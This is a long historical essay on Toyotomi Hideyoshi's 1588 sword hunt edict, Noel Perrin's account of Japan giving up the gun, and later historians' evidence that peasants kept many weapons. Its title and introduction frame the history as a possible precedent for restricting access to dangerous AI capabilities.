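# Hideyoshi's 1588 sword hunt as a precedent for restricting access to AI

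## The edict of 1588: what it ordered and how weapons were collected

The sword hunt (*katanagari*) of 1588 was an official collection of weapons from Japan's peasants. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord then unifying the country after a century of civil war, ordered it in an edict of three short articles. In 1979 the American writer Noel Perrin presented the edict as the first step in Japan's giving up firearms, and other writers have since used his account in arguments about gun control, nuclear weapons and technological restraint. The account is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because one proposal would let only governments and approved organisations hold the most dangerous capabilities. Any such comparison depends on what Hideyoshi ordered and what his lords collected.

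### Civil war and armed villages

From the late fifteenth century no ruler in Kyoto could command the provinces. Daimyo, lords who each ruled a domain with their own warriors, fought one another for land. The warriors (*bushi* or samurai) were in principle a hereditary class with the right and duty to fight, but the wars blurred the line between them and everyone else. Peasants (*hyakusho*, the registered villagers, mostly farmers but also hunters and fishers) commonly owned swords, and many fought. They also joined *ikki*, leagues of villagers, local warriors or religious believers who swore to act together, often in revolt against a lord or his taxes. In his 1591 *Letter to the Viceroy of the Indies*, a reply to the Portuguese governor at Goa, Toyotomi wrote that Japan had for many years known "more days of disorder than days of peace".

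The German sociologist Max Weber later defined the state as the body that successfully claims the sole right to use or license violence in its territory, known as the state monopoly on force. By that definition, sixteenth-century Japan had either no state or several dozen small ones, and in many places the villages were armed powers that a lord had to bargain with.

Hideyoshi came from a humble family and rose through the wars, serving the warlord Oda Nobunaga. After Nobunaga died in 1582, Hideyoshi took over his conquests, and by 1588 he was imperial regent and controlled most of the country outside the east and north. That spring the emperor visited Hideyoshi's palace in Kyoto, and more than two dozen daimyo swore to the gods to obey Hideyoshi in everything.

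Hideyoshi had already disarmed one community in 1585, when he laid down rules for Mount Koya, a great Buddhist monastery whose monks bore arms, after a campaign in the provinces south of Osaka. *The Purpose and Process of Creating the Sword Hunting Order* (Yabe, 2021) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that years of war and bands of evildoers had filled the mountain with weapons. He forbade them all from then on and told the monks to keep to their prayers. The whole monastery sealed an oath in blood. Hideyoshi confirmed its lands and gave 10,000 *koku* of rice (one koku fed a person for about a year) to rebuild the main hall. This exchange of weapons for security and a religious benefit resembles the bargain he offered the peasants three years later, although Yabe doubts that the two measures were directly connected.

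The second episode was a revolt in Higo, a province on the southern island of Kyushu. Hideyoshi conquered Kyushu in 1587, and within months leagues of local warriors and villagers in Higo rose against the lord he had installed there. Some historians see the edict, issued the following summer, as his response to the revolt, but others dispute this.

### The three articles

The edict is dated the 8th day of the 7th month, or 29 August 1588 in the Western calendar. Nineteen originals and copies survive, and no two match exactly in wording and spelling. Some give the month but not the day. One of the originals went to the Shimazu, the daimyo of Satsuma in southern Kyushu. It is a single sheet 130 centimetres wide and is now a National Treasure. The University of Tokyo's *豊臣秀吉掟書・刀狩令* ("Toyotomi Hideyoshi's regulations: the sword hunt edict") transcribes it in full.

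In the first article Hideyoshi forbade the peasants of the provinces to possess swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other kind of weapon. Some English versions make the ban sound broader than it was. The translation printed with Toyotomi's letter has "the people of the various provinces", and Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*, a teaching page on a later sword law, describes a prohibition on everyone outside the samurai class. The Japanese word is *hyakusho*, peasants, and the text does not mention townspeople or clergy. The article restricts possession, which a law can treat separately from wearing a weapon in public or using it against people. Under its wording, a villager who never took his sword out of the house was in breach.

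The same article gives the reason, which is largely revenue. It says that peasants who pile up needless implements hold back their taxes and dues, may plot an ikki (uprising), and may commit outrages against the warriors who live off the land. Hideyoshi would of course punish them, but then their fields would go untilled and the estate would yield nothing, so the lords were to collect all the weapons beforehand. Hideyoshi took for granted that he could crush a village revolt. The article sets no penalty for a peasant who simply keeps a sword.

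In the second article, Hideyoshi promised that the swords and short swords would not go to waste. They would become nails and clamps for the Great Buddha he was building at Hokoji, his new temple in Kyoto, so the peasants would benefit in this life and the next. The Japanese words mean nails and clamps, the fittings that hold a large timber structure together, although some modern accounts, including the introduction to the translation printed with Toyotomi's letter, say the metal went into casting the statue itself.

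This second article covers only blades, not the bows, spears and guns of the first, and the edict contains no instruction about what should happen to those other weapons once the lords had sent them in. The same omission appears in the Shimazu original and in both of the other copies that Yabe prints, although these texts otherwise differ from one another in many small ways. It could still be loose drafting, but it matters a good deal to any reading of the edict as a measure against firearms.

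In the third article Hideyoshi told the peasants that they and their descendants would prosper if they kept only farm tools and devoted themselves to farming. He said he was issuing the order out of compassion for them, and that it would be the foundation of a safe country and a happy people. He cited Yao, a legendary sage emperor of China, who had pacified his realm and used precious swords as farm tools. In Japan, he said, "there is no precedent for such an act" (David Lu's translation, on the Samurai Revolution page). That claim is true, if at all, only of turning swords to peaceful use or of the scale of the plan, because earlier rulers had also collected weapons. SamuraiWiki's *Sword Hunt* names Hojo Yasutoki, a thirteenth-century regent, and Shibata Katsuie, a general of Hideyoshi's own generation. The copy sent to Kato Yoshiaki, lord of the island of Awaji, omits the remark about precedent.

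Some contemporaries doubted the edict's pious reasons. Nine days after the date of the edict, a monk at Tamon'in, a subtemple of the Kofukuji monastery in Nara, wrote in the temple diary that all the peasants' swords were to become nails for the Great Buddha. This would save people from dying in sword fights now and profit their souls later. He added a rumour that the real purpose was to stop ikki, and concluded with the words "Various stratagems".

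This entry is better evidence of how people received the order than of a hidden motive, although people often cite it for the latter. Hideyoshi mentioned revolt in the first article of the edict, which his lords could read. The monk's version of the official reasons also includes one that is not in the edict, preventing deaths in brawls. Officials may have told the public about brawls and salvation and kept the passage on taxes and revolt for the lords, in which case the monk correctly guessed what he had not been told.

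### Who collected the weapons, and what came in

Hideyoshi had no administration of his own in most villages, so he ordered the lords of provinces (daimyo), the warriors who held estates under them, and the deputies who managed land on a lord's behalf to collect the weapons and send them to him. Yabe stresses that the edict was in form a command to daimyo rather than a criminal law for peasants. He is most certain that it went to the Kobayakawa, Shimazu, Otomo and Tachibana houses, the lords Kato Kiyomasa and Kato Yoshiaki, and one temple, Kozanji.

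Mori Terumoto, the most powerful daimyo of western Honshu, was travelling to Kyoto to pay his respects when he received a letter under Hideyoshi's red seal. It arrived on the 11th day of that month, three days after the date of the edict. According to an account of the journey, the letter concerned timber for the Great Buddha and the sword hunt in Terumoto's provinces. Hideyoshi was evidently collecting wood and iron from him for the same building at the same time. The temple on the list of recipients also suggests that the Buddha was a real building project that needed nails, whatever other purposes it served, because the temple's founder, the monk Mokujiki Ogo, was in charge of construction.

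Other records of the collection mention little besides swords. A priest of the Kasuga shrine in Nara wrote on the 12th day that the regent was taking all the swords of the peasants in his provinces. In the 9th month Hideyoshi wrote to Ryuzoji Masaie, a daimyo in Kyushu, about promptly collecting the peasants' "swords and short swords" and sending them up. He did not mention guns in that letter either.

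The best-known figures come from Kaga, a province on the Sea of Japan coast. SamuraiWiki gives the return for one county there of about 3,400 households:

| Item | Number collected | Per 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| Swords | 1,073 | 32 |
| Short swords | 1,540 | 45 |
| Daggers | 700 | 21 |
| Spears | 160 | 5 |
| Suits of armor | 500 | 15 |

Swords and short swords together come to 2,613, or about 0.8 per household, and close to one if daggers are included. That is a large number for a rural county, and it supports the picture of a countryside full of weapons. It also shows that at least one lord's officials took the work seriously. But nobody recorded how many weapons the villagers had owned beforehand, so the share the officials took is unknown. A family that gave up one of its three swords would be counted the same as a family that gave up its only one.

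The list contains no guns, but Nakasendo Way's *Sword Hunt*, a glossary entry on a travel company's history site, reports that an unnamed district gave up nearly 1,100 long swords, 1,500 short swords, 700 knives and 500 guns. The other numbers match the Kaga return so closely that this must be the same document, with the 500 suits of armor changed to guns at some point. SamuraiWiki is better sourced, because it cites a Japanese collection of historical sources published by Kodama Kota and Okubo Toshiaki in 1960 and a textbook by historian Albert Craig. Neither website reproduces the original Japanese, and the item that one calls armor and the other calls guns may have been something else. Until someone settles the point from the document itself, the 500 guns should not count as evidence that the sword hunt removed firearms from the villages.

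Collections continued after the first summer. Maeda Toshiie, another of Hideyoshi's great lords, carried out a hunt in the 11th month of 1588, although no copy of the edict to him is known. In 1590, after his armies had subdued the north, Hideyoshi declared that he had taken the weapons of peasants throughout the sixty-odd provinces of Japan and would now do the same in the two northern ones. Historians dispute how far his claim about the sixty-odd provinces was true.

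SamuraiWiki describes the outcome of the edict and Hideyoshi's other measures as a "monopoly on violence" held by the samurai, roughly 5 per cent of the population. Weber's phrase fits only loosely, because he meant a monopoly held by a state, and the warriors of 1588 served many different daimyo who had fought one another, and Hideyoshi, only a few years earlier. The edict left the daimyo's armies intact. Hideyoshi did claim one part of Weber's monopoly, the right to decide which classes of people could be armed.

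### The piracy order and the edict of 1591

Hideyoshi also issued an order against piracy that bears the same date as the sword hunt edict. Yabe argues from its contents that Hideyoshi's clerks wrote it at least about twenty days later and backdated it. The order required local officials to register every boatman and fisherman and to take a written oath from each that he would never turn pirate. A lord who let pirates operate from his land would lose that land permanently.

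In 1591 Hideyoshi followed with an edict on social status, an early legal step in what historians call status separation (*heino bunri*), the division of warriors from farmers by law, residence, landholding and dress. He ordered villages and towns to expel any man who had left military service since the previous summer and settled among them. He also forbade peasants to abandon their fields for trade or wage labour, and barred lords from hiring a retainer who had left his master without permission. The edict held whole villages responsible for breaches of the first two rules. Under the third, a new master who let a runaway retainer escape owed the old master three heads in compensation.

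## Perrin's account of 1979: from the sword hunt to the end of the gun

Noel Perrin (1927–2004) was an essayist and a professor of English at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, not a historian of Japan. He fought in the Korean War. According to an essay on the website of the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, his interest began when American-led troops reached the Chinese border and he learned that a Japanese army armed with guns had got there centuries earlier. This did not fit the American picture of the samurai with his two swords. Almost thirty years later, Perrin published *Giving Up the Gun: Japan's Reversion to the Sword, 1543–1879*, an illustrated book of about 120 pages.

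Perrin wrote his book about Japan with nuclear weapons in mind, to find out whether a society that has mastered a weapon can give it up. *Giving Up the Bomb*, a review in the American alternative-technology magazine *Rain*, quotes his concession that Japan offers "no exact analogy to the world's present dilemma about nuclear weapons". It also quotes his reply to people who think progress is unstoppable, that it "is something we can guide, and direct, and even stop." In a passage printed in the Nippon Foundation essay, perhaps translated back from Japanese, he goes further and calls Japan's experiment a model for the whole world. According to Watt's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin's afterword also challenges the belief that people who learn to alter DNA will inevitably do it.

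Perrin claimed that Japan mastered the gun and then chose to stop using it. If this is true, it shows that a society can give up a technology it has mastered. He also claimed that the case should give hope about nuclear weapons, but that follows only if Japan's circumstances resembled the modern world's in the ways that matter.

### The argument in steps

In 1543, Portuguese sailors landed on the southern island of Tanegashima with two matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. The local lord bought them, and smiths were soon making copies. Perrin counts 10,000 gunners on one side at a battle in 1575, and 40,000 in the armies that invaded Korea some twenty years later. He thought Japan by then had more and better guns than any European country, and soldiers more skilled in using them, and was behind only in artillery. In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026)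 suspects that the victor of 1575, Oda Nobunaga, had fewer guns than writers usually say. But gun units made up about 30 per cent of the Japanese forces in Korea, so this part of Perrin's account holds up well.

The gun's success made it a problem for the warriors. They customarily opened a battle by exchanging ritual compliments. Perrin describes a battle of 1548 in which a force with matchlocks lost because it exchanged compliments first and did not have its guns ready. In 1575 Nobunaga skipped the courtesies and hid his gunners behind breastworks. Perrin writes, in a line that Rain quotes, "Efficient weapons tend to overshadow the men who use them." A peasant could quickly learn to use a matchlock and then kill a man who had trained with the sword all his life.

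Perrin says that in the sword hunt of 1588, Hideyoshi used the Great Buddha to collect guns as well as swords from everyone outside the warrior class. The evidence for this part of his account is thin, since neither the edict's promise about the Buddha nor the better-sourced Kaga return mentions guns.

In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, imposed most of the restrictions on guns. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* summarises his description of the method. In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and powder to move to Nagahama, near Kyoto, and to clear every order with the government before filling it. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost no orders except the shogunate's own. The government also paid the smiths when they made nothing, which encouraged them to comply, although the pay was low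 and many turned to making swords. It then gradually ordered fewer guns. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that, in Perrin's account, the shogunate never formally outlawed the gun.

The last big fight with guns was a peasant rising, with many Christians among the rebels, at Shimabara in Kyushu in 1637. Perrin argues that the Japanese then left guns out of war for two centuries. The shogun "was simply not interested" when Dutch traders offered him flintlock pistols, a newer type that makes its own spark. The period ended after 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with the weapons they had.

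As evidence that the gun had been forgotten, Perrin cites John Rodgers, an American naval officer who landed on Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". This was one visitor's impression, which he had little means of checking. The blog post also describes thousands of old matchlocks that were still in government storehouses after 1868, when the new imperial government fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebel samurai. So the country's rulers had kept many of their guns and had, at most, stopped fighting with them and improving them.

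Perrin offers five reasons why this was possible in Japan when a similar dislike of guns in Europe came to nothing:

- The warrior class was large and resented peasants with guns.
- Foreigners thought Japan too strong to invade, so it could afford worse weapons.
- The sword had a standing as a mark of honour and rank that no European weapon could match.
- Many Japanese associated guns with foreigners, and despised the Christianity and commerce that came with them.
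- Swordsmanship looked graceful, while a man firing a matchlock had to crouch or kneel in ungainly positions.

Security probably matters most of these. A ruler who expected an invasion could hardly have let his weapons fall two centuries behind, and the policy collapsed as soon as a stronger navy appeared. Even the Nippon Foundation essay, which is sympathetic to Perrin, finds it implausible that a state would neglect its defences for ethical or aesthetic reasons alone.

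The argument from the sword's prestige is weaker, because warriors gave the gun prestige too. According to Galindo García, eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. In *Displaying Authority*, a thesis on Tokugawa ceremony, Lauro (2012) rejects the phrase "reversion to the sword" and describes warriors carrying guns in parades and at weddings and funerals. Perrin knew some of this. estcrh (2016), defending him on a collectors' forum, points out that Perrin reproduces a picture of samurai with matchlocks and calls them "gentlemen musketeers".

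### Why gun output fell

Perrin's best-known figures are for the shogunate's gun orders. In 1673 it had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, an average of about 190 guns a year. For most of the eighteenth century the numbers were 35 and 250, or about 140 a year. The first matchlocks arrived 32 years before the battle of 1575. At the 1673 rate, smiths would have made about 6,200 guns in that time, too few to arm the 10,000 men Perrin places at the battle.

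Galindo García gives almost the same numbers as Perrin, but as totals for whole periods, with 53 large and 334 small guns between 1625 and 1673, then 34 and 250 between 1706 and 1714. He presents this as a fall, but if the numbers are totals, Nagahama's output rose fourfold, from about 8 guns a year to more than 30, so Perrin's reading makes better sense.

Even on that reading, the figures cover one gunmaking centre. Sakai, a merchant port near Osaka, made far more. Galindo García collects these figures for it:

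| Period | Guns made at Sakai |
|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 a year |
| 1653 | 3,883 |
| 1657 | 2,483 |
| 1660s | about 2,500 a year |
| 1688–1704 | about 500 in one passage, under 50 in another |

The article's two figures in the last row contradict each other, although both point to a steep fall. The earlier rise is harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. If the order of 1607 had really confined gunmaking to Nagahama, Sakai could not have increased its output more than eightfold by the 1660s. The rise is equally hard to reconcile with the view that peace alone ended the trade, because Sakai's output kept growing for decades after the civil wars ended in 1615.

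Much of the later demand came from the countryside. In 1657 the shogunate restricted guns in the Kanto, the region around its capital Edo (now Tokyo), but allowed them for hunting and scaring animals away from crops. In 1661 it ordered officials there to license hunters and confiscate other guns. The number of legally registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667, and Galindo García thinks recognizing lawful uses increased demand. That may have kept the trade going, but it cannot explain the whole boom, because Sakai's recorded peak came in 1653, before the 1657 edict.

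The timing of the decline supports regulation as the cause. Galindo García reports that output dropped most sharply around 1673, after the Kanto rules, and around 1704, after the shogun Tsunayoshi had extended such rules to the whole country. Sakai had 67 gunsmiths in 1695 and about 20 in 1715. By then Japan had been at peace for generations, so peace does not explain why the trade shrank when it did.

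Customers still wanted guns. Village gunsmiths took business from Sakai and from Kunitomo, the gunmaking village beside Nagahama. Smiths in Sakai could not accept private commissions until 1746, and those in Kunitomo could not until 1731. People also made and sold unlicensed guns in secret. The official figures therefore exaggerate the fall in demand, and probably the fall in total output.

The lords are a separate question, on which historians disagree. Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan who reviewed Perrin's book, thought the explanation simple: "Guns went out of style because war ended." Peter Lorge, a historian of warfare in Asia, likewise says that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. The blog post contrasts their view with that of Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate shut down gunmaking deliberately. He says that once the daimyo could not buy guns at home or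 abroad, the shogunate did not need to make many itself.

At least one lord wanted guns he was not supposed to have. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the daimyo of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden gun works in his own domain. He would hardly have taken that risk if peace had made guns useless. But Astroth goes too far in saying that gunmaking "ceased in the seventeenth century", since Sakai's gunmakers were busiest in the middle of that century.

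Lauro attributes the decline to a combination of the absence of war, the restrictions and limited contact with foreigners, and adds that production never stopped. That seems right. Peace better explains why armies needed few new guns, while regulation better explains when the established gunmaking towns lost their trade. The two causes are also hard to separate, because the shogunate kept the peace partly by keeping the daimyo short of weapons.

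### Reception and later uses

American reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock", and the *New York Times Book Review* called the book an "elegant monograph". Edwin Reischauer, a historian of Japan and former American ambassador there, called it "a significant story" in a blurb reproduced on the Goodreads page for *Giving Up the Gun*.

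Watt, a historian of modern Europe who reviewed Perrin's book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, enjoyed the story but was not at all sure that events in a closed feudal country during a long peace could show that technology is controllable. Perrin had also written that Japan's experience proved "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life", and Watt could not see that it proved this at all.

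Specialists in Japan were unenthusiastic about Perrin's account from the start, and later historians there rejected its central claim for lack of archival evidence. The account remained influential outside their field. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, a study of that influence, Enomoto (2018) found that most English-language writing on Japan's past gun controls relied heavily on Perrin. Some of it made larger claims than he had. Perrin's gun-free period begins after 1637 and lasts about two centuries. David Hemenway, a Harvard professor of health policy, wrote that Japan gave up the gun for three centuries starting in the late sixteenth, which puts the beginning at about the time of the sword hunt.

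The fullest use of the story in arms control is a 2012 chapter by Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher at a German institute on disarmament. Under a heading that awards Japan the prize for the most successful gun-control programme, he draws four lessons for countries trying to control small arms:

1. Treat guns and violence as separate problems. The shogunate suppressed guns but left some outlet for violence, since a warrior could kill a commoner if he reported it fully and used no gun.
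2. Give local powers a stake. The domains helped because an armed populace threatened them too.
3. Build gun control into a shared ethos. In Japan, he says, people came to see guns as unmanly and dishonourable.
4. Make people feel safe, because those who feel threatened will not give up their weapons.

The third lesson depends most on Perrin being right about the sword, and the schools of marksmanship are evidence against it. The second needs qualifying because a lord who had good reason to disarm his peasants had no such reason to disarm himself, as the secret works at Sendai shows. The first and fourth lessons could hold even if guns never disappeared, because they are mainly about keeping order.

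David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, accepts the same history but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Hideyoshi and the shoguns could remove guns because they ran a harsh dictatorship on isolated islands, and that the result was a culture that puts the group above the individual. In his view, Western democracies could not easily copy such a policy and should not want to. Ashkenazi and Kopel disagree about whether Japan is a good model, but both arguments depend on the guns having disappeared, so their disagreement gave neither side a reason to check whether that happened.

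The story also reached classrooms. A reading guide published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) for a course on culture and technology assumes that Japan turned back "the tide of progress on the gun", and asks students what people can learn from this "to save ourselves from destruction".

Other writers have continued to apply Perrin's account to nuclear weapons, his own concern. Rain reviewed his book together with a 1979 collection on the dangers of nuclear war, and advised readers to start with Perrin because disarmament would otherwise seem inconceivable. The blog post, written in 2021, argues that disarming Japan's rival lords was a little like disarming the world's rival powers, because Japan under the Tokugawa was about as close to a sealed system as a complex society gets.

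But the lords did not disarm by agreement. Tokugawa Ieyasu had beaten his rivals in battle in 1600, and his government then held members of the lords' families hostage, limited their fortifications and kept its own arsenal. No state today has that kind of power over other nuclear-armed states.

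## What historians found after Perrin: weapons kept and aims disputed

Historians can check Perrin's central claim by counting guns in old records, and from the 1980s several in Japan did so. Tsukamoto Manabu wrote on gun control under the shogun Tsunayoshi in 1983. Fujiki Hisashi, a specialist in medieval Japan, wrote on Hideyoshi's peacemaking in 1985 and on the sword hunt in 2005. Takei Koichi published a book in 2010 whose title means "the peasants who did not let go of their guns". Enomoto summarises much of this work in English. Howell (2009) built on Tsukamoto's research in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, a study of villages in the hinterland of Edo, where he found guns "surprisingly common".

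### Guns in the villages

Lords kept lists of the guns in their villages, so most of the evidence comes from the people who were trying to control them. Enomoto collects these figures from Fujiki and Takei:

| Place | Year | Guns held by peasants | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1634 | 1,630 | The daimyo's own survey |
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1641 | 2,173 | The daimyo's own survey |
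| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 | Domain records |
| Shiiba, a mountain district in Kyushu | 1745 | 436 | Count of hunting guns in 955 households |
| Shiiba | 1836 | 586 | Count of hunting guns |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | List of authorised guns |

In Matsumoto, the domain's warriors held only 200 guns, about a fifth as many as the peasants. The comparison for Mibu is weaker, because Takei compares the 158 guns peasants had in 1863 with the 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogunate in 1633, 230 years earlier, and the lord may have owned more than the required 80. Shiiba had a very high rate of about 46 guns per 100 households, but people there lived partly by hunting, and a rice-growing plain would have had fewer.

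Galindo García breaks down what is almost certainly the same Matsumoto count into 439 guns for scaring animals, 87 for hunting, 14 for self-defence and 500 that officials confiscated. The domain therefore took nearly half of the 1,040 guns it found. Peasants still kept many guns, but officials were willing to confiscate large numbers when they saw no good use for them. For the larger domains of Owari and Kishu, he reports 3,080 and 8,013 confiscated guns, against 2,780 and 6,994 that peasants kept for hunting or scaring animals. The confiscation figures may instead be totals of all guns found, in which case both domains confiscated a much smaller share.

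Nobody has a reliable national figure for the number of guns. Galindo García repeats an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 for the whole Edo period, but Howell points out that this estimate is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number could be far higher. Peasants also hid guns. When shogunate inspectors toured the Kanto in the late 1830s, they found unregistered guns in 498 villages. At Sanbagawa, one of the villages Howell studied, local officials counted 94 guns a week before the inspectors came, then counted again and found six more.

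Records from Amakusa, a group of islands in the Karatsu domain, show that people there still had many weapons half a century after the sword hunt. Islanders who joined the Shimabara rising of 1637–38 used guns against the government. Government forces killed most of the rebels and their families, an estimated 37,000 people. Terazawa Katataka, the lord of Karatsu, then disarmed the remaining rebels in his territory. There cannot have been many of them, yet he collected 324 guns, 1,450 swords and short swords, and some bows and spears.

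The shogunate removed Terazawa for failing to prevent the rising. His successor, Yamazaki Ieharu, gave the weapons back to the peasants as soon as he took office in 1639. According to Enomoto, the peasants used their guns daily to hunt pests. That is probably why Yamazaki returned the weapons, and he evidently valued this use at least as much as an unarmed peasantry.

Guns had survived partly because Hideyoshi's officials never looked for them very hard. A 1590 report from the Senboku district lists 2,980 swords and short swords but only 26 guns. Fujiki found orders from Hideyoshi's time that allowed peasants to keep guns for use against boar, deer and other animals. The government seems to have banned firing guns in three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, but it did not ban owning them there.

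### Rules on wearing and using weapons

Villagers kept swords too, and the rules on wearing them varied by domain. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, the daimyo who surveyed the guns of Kumamoto, ordered ordinary peasants to wear a short sword and village headmen to wear both a long and a short one, and he penalised those who did not. In 1619 the lord of the Satake domain, in the north, had banned peasants and townspeople from wearing short swords longer than 49 centimetres, swords with long handles and red lacquered sheaths, certain hairstyles and a drooping moustache.

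The Satake order was more or less a dress code. It kept commoners from looking like warriors and helped officials deal with outlaws, who liked flashy clothes and big swords. Townspeople in Edo could wear short swords, and until the shogunate stopped it in 1683, they could also wear long ones on special occasions. They could still own long swords after that. The authorities guarded the privilege of wearing a long and a short sword together, which marked a man as a warrior.

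Domains licensed guns. Hunters owned theirs, but a farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, and the farmer borrowed it for a season or a year with a wooden tag as his permit. The domain kept the register, and the village handled daily control. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted. Another sealed a gun that was no longer used. Villages also had to tell the domain before they repaired or replaced a gun.

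The heaviest punishments were for using weapons in disputes. In 1592 two villages in Settsu, near Osaka, fought a pitched battle over irrigation water, and Hideyoshi had 83 peasants crucified. Hatanaka Toshiyuki quotes Fujiki's account of this in a critical review of Fujiki's 2005 book. In 1610 the Tokugawa shogunate forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land or water, and threatened to wipe out their village if they did. Fujiki found that some villages with hundreds of weapons avoided fighting their neighbours because they feared the government's response.

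Ordinary violence continued. An Edo magistrate's record from the late seventeenth century lists about 300 deaths and injuries, about 250 of them apparently caused by blades. It gives the type of blade in about 100 cases, and 70 of those involved short swords, the weapon townspeople could legally wear.

Lords and protesters developed a tacit rule that neither would shoot at the other. Peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Lords held back because they would have lost their standing as rulers if they had shot their own peasants, and by the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate also forbade them to shoot unless the protesters used guns first. Fujiki called this restraint a miracle of history and credited it to a shared wish never to return to civil war.

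Hatanaka has a more practical explanation for the peasants' restraint. Most protests were petitions, in which peasants accepted the lord's right to rule and asked for things such as lower taxes. A peasant could lawfully hold a gun as a farm tool, but if he aimed it at an official, he made his protest a crime and lost any chance of getting what he wanted. Hatanaka also thinks Fujiki overstates how long the restraint lasted. It began after the Shimabara rising and was breaking down in the early nineteenth century, so it lasted roughly a century and a half.

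Two later risings in the same region support Hatanaka. Kawamoto Yoshio (2003), in a study of the weapons rebels carried, reports that leaders of the Bushu rising of 1866 told people to bring sickles, saws and axes and to leave swords and spears at home, and that people obeyed. Eighteen years later, the organisers of the Chichibu rising told people to bring guns, swords and bamboo spears. The old lords had gone by then, so a rule about how to bargain with them had lost its purpose, whereas a deep aversion to weapons would probably have lasted longer than eighteen years.

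Enomoto adds that peasants had less need of weapons once somebody else protected them. Before unification, villages had to fight off bandits and aggressive neighbours themselves. Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa offered courts for disputes over boundaries and water, and the domains dealt with outlaws. Villagers' response when that protection weakened fits this explanation well. Howell finds that they treated guns as farm tools for most of the period, but came to see them as weapons again from the 1840s, as masterless samurai and gangs of landless men spread through the countryside. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised to send two hunters and twelve farmers with licensed guns if officials issued a call to arms.

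### What Hideyoshi wanted

If peasants kept so many weapons, either the sword hunt failed or Hideyoshi had an aim other than disarming them. Yabe reviews the main positions before offering his own.

Kuwata Tadachika, writing in 1943, took Hideyoshi's words about revolt at face value. In his account, Hideyoshi began collecting weapons in about 1585 to stop the armed leagues south of Osaka, then collected them from monks, and later extended the policy to every lord's domain. This separated warriors, monks and farmers and prepared for the long Tokugawa peace. A 2013 high-school textbook still gives much the same explanation. It fits the first article of the edict and the rumour that the monk in Nara wrote down. But Hideyoshi let peasants keep guns to shoot boar, which he would hardly have done if he had mainly feared revolt.

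Fujiki thought the real aim was to establish that a peasant needed a licence to wear a sword. He saw the edict as a law about status and as one of several peace measures, in which Hideyoshi also banned private wars by daimyo, village fights over water and woodland, and piracy. Fujiki's *Toyotomi heiwarei to sengoku shakai* (1985), or "The Toyotomi peace orders and Warring States society", traces the ban on village fighting from cases of the 1580s into the Tokugawa period. His theory explains why officials collected swords and largely ignored guns, and why later lords cared so much about sheaths and moustaches. It is harder to reconcile with the edict's wording, because Hideyoshi banned possessing weapons rather than wearing them, and named guns among those forbidden.

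Other historians have challenged Fujiki's wider theory. In a study of Hideyoshi's ceasefire order to Kyushu, Oshita Shigetoshi (2010) argues that Hideyoshi gave the order in 1585 because he could not easily send an army then, and that he was keeping open the options of both peace and war. Oshita therefore rejects the idea that the order was part of a general peace law. The sword hunt edict could still have been about status without the wider theory, but that reading is less persuasive without it.

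Hatanaka accepts Fujiki's facts about the weapons but still calls the sword hunt disarmament. Hideyoshi declared that peasants should not have weapons, and his lords did confiscate many. The disagreement is partly about what "disarmament" means, but a count of guns also doesn't show the difference between a peasant who borrows one from his lord to protect his crops and a peasant who keeps one to protect himself from his lord.

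Hirai Kazusa (2017) questions an assumption behind both Kuwata's and Fujiki's theories, that Hideyoshi was trying to separate warriors from farmers. Hirai breaks this separation into five changes:

- Soldiering became a profession instead of something farmers also did.
- Warriors and peasants came to hold land on different terms.
- Warriors changed where they lived.
- Peasants lost the right to possess weapons.
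- Warriors and peasants became distinct legal classes.

Hirai then asks whether Hideyoshi's government intended these changes, or whether historians have read a later outcome back into its orders. Evidence from southern Kyushu gives good grounds for doubt. Miyazaki Katsunori's (1993) study of revolts there describes the Kagoshima and Hitoyoshi domains, where a large share of villagers, including the headmen, held warrior status. Kagoshima belonged to the Shimazu, who had received an original of the edict. Hirai's doubts leave the edict's purpose unexplained.

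Fujita Tatsuo (2001) relied on the second article to argue that Hideyoshi issued both the sword hunt edict and the piracy order to set up a transport system that would bring nails and clamps to the Great Buddha. This explains the letter to Mori Terumoto about timber well, along with the copy that went to the construction manager's temple. It explains the rest of the text less well, because a builder short of iron had no reason to demand bows, which contain almost none.

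### The lords who received it

Kuwata, Fujiki and Fujita all assumed that the edict covered nearly all of Hideyoshi's territory, and the University of Tokyo describes it as issued to the entire country. Yamamoto Hirofumi argued in 2009 that Hideyoshi sent it mainly to daimyo in Kyushu, to disarm the countryside after the Higo revolt. The date and most of the known recipients fit this argument, but one recipient, Kato Yoshiaki, was based on Awaji, near Osaka. Yamamoto could only say that there had been no need to send him a copy. A policy aimed at Kyushu also does not explain why officials collected swords in Kaga, hundreds of kilometres away.

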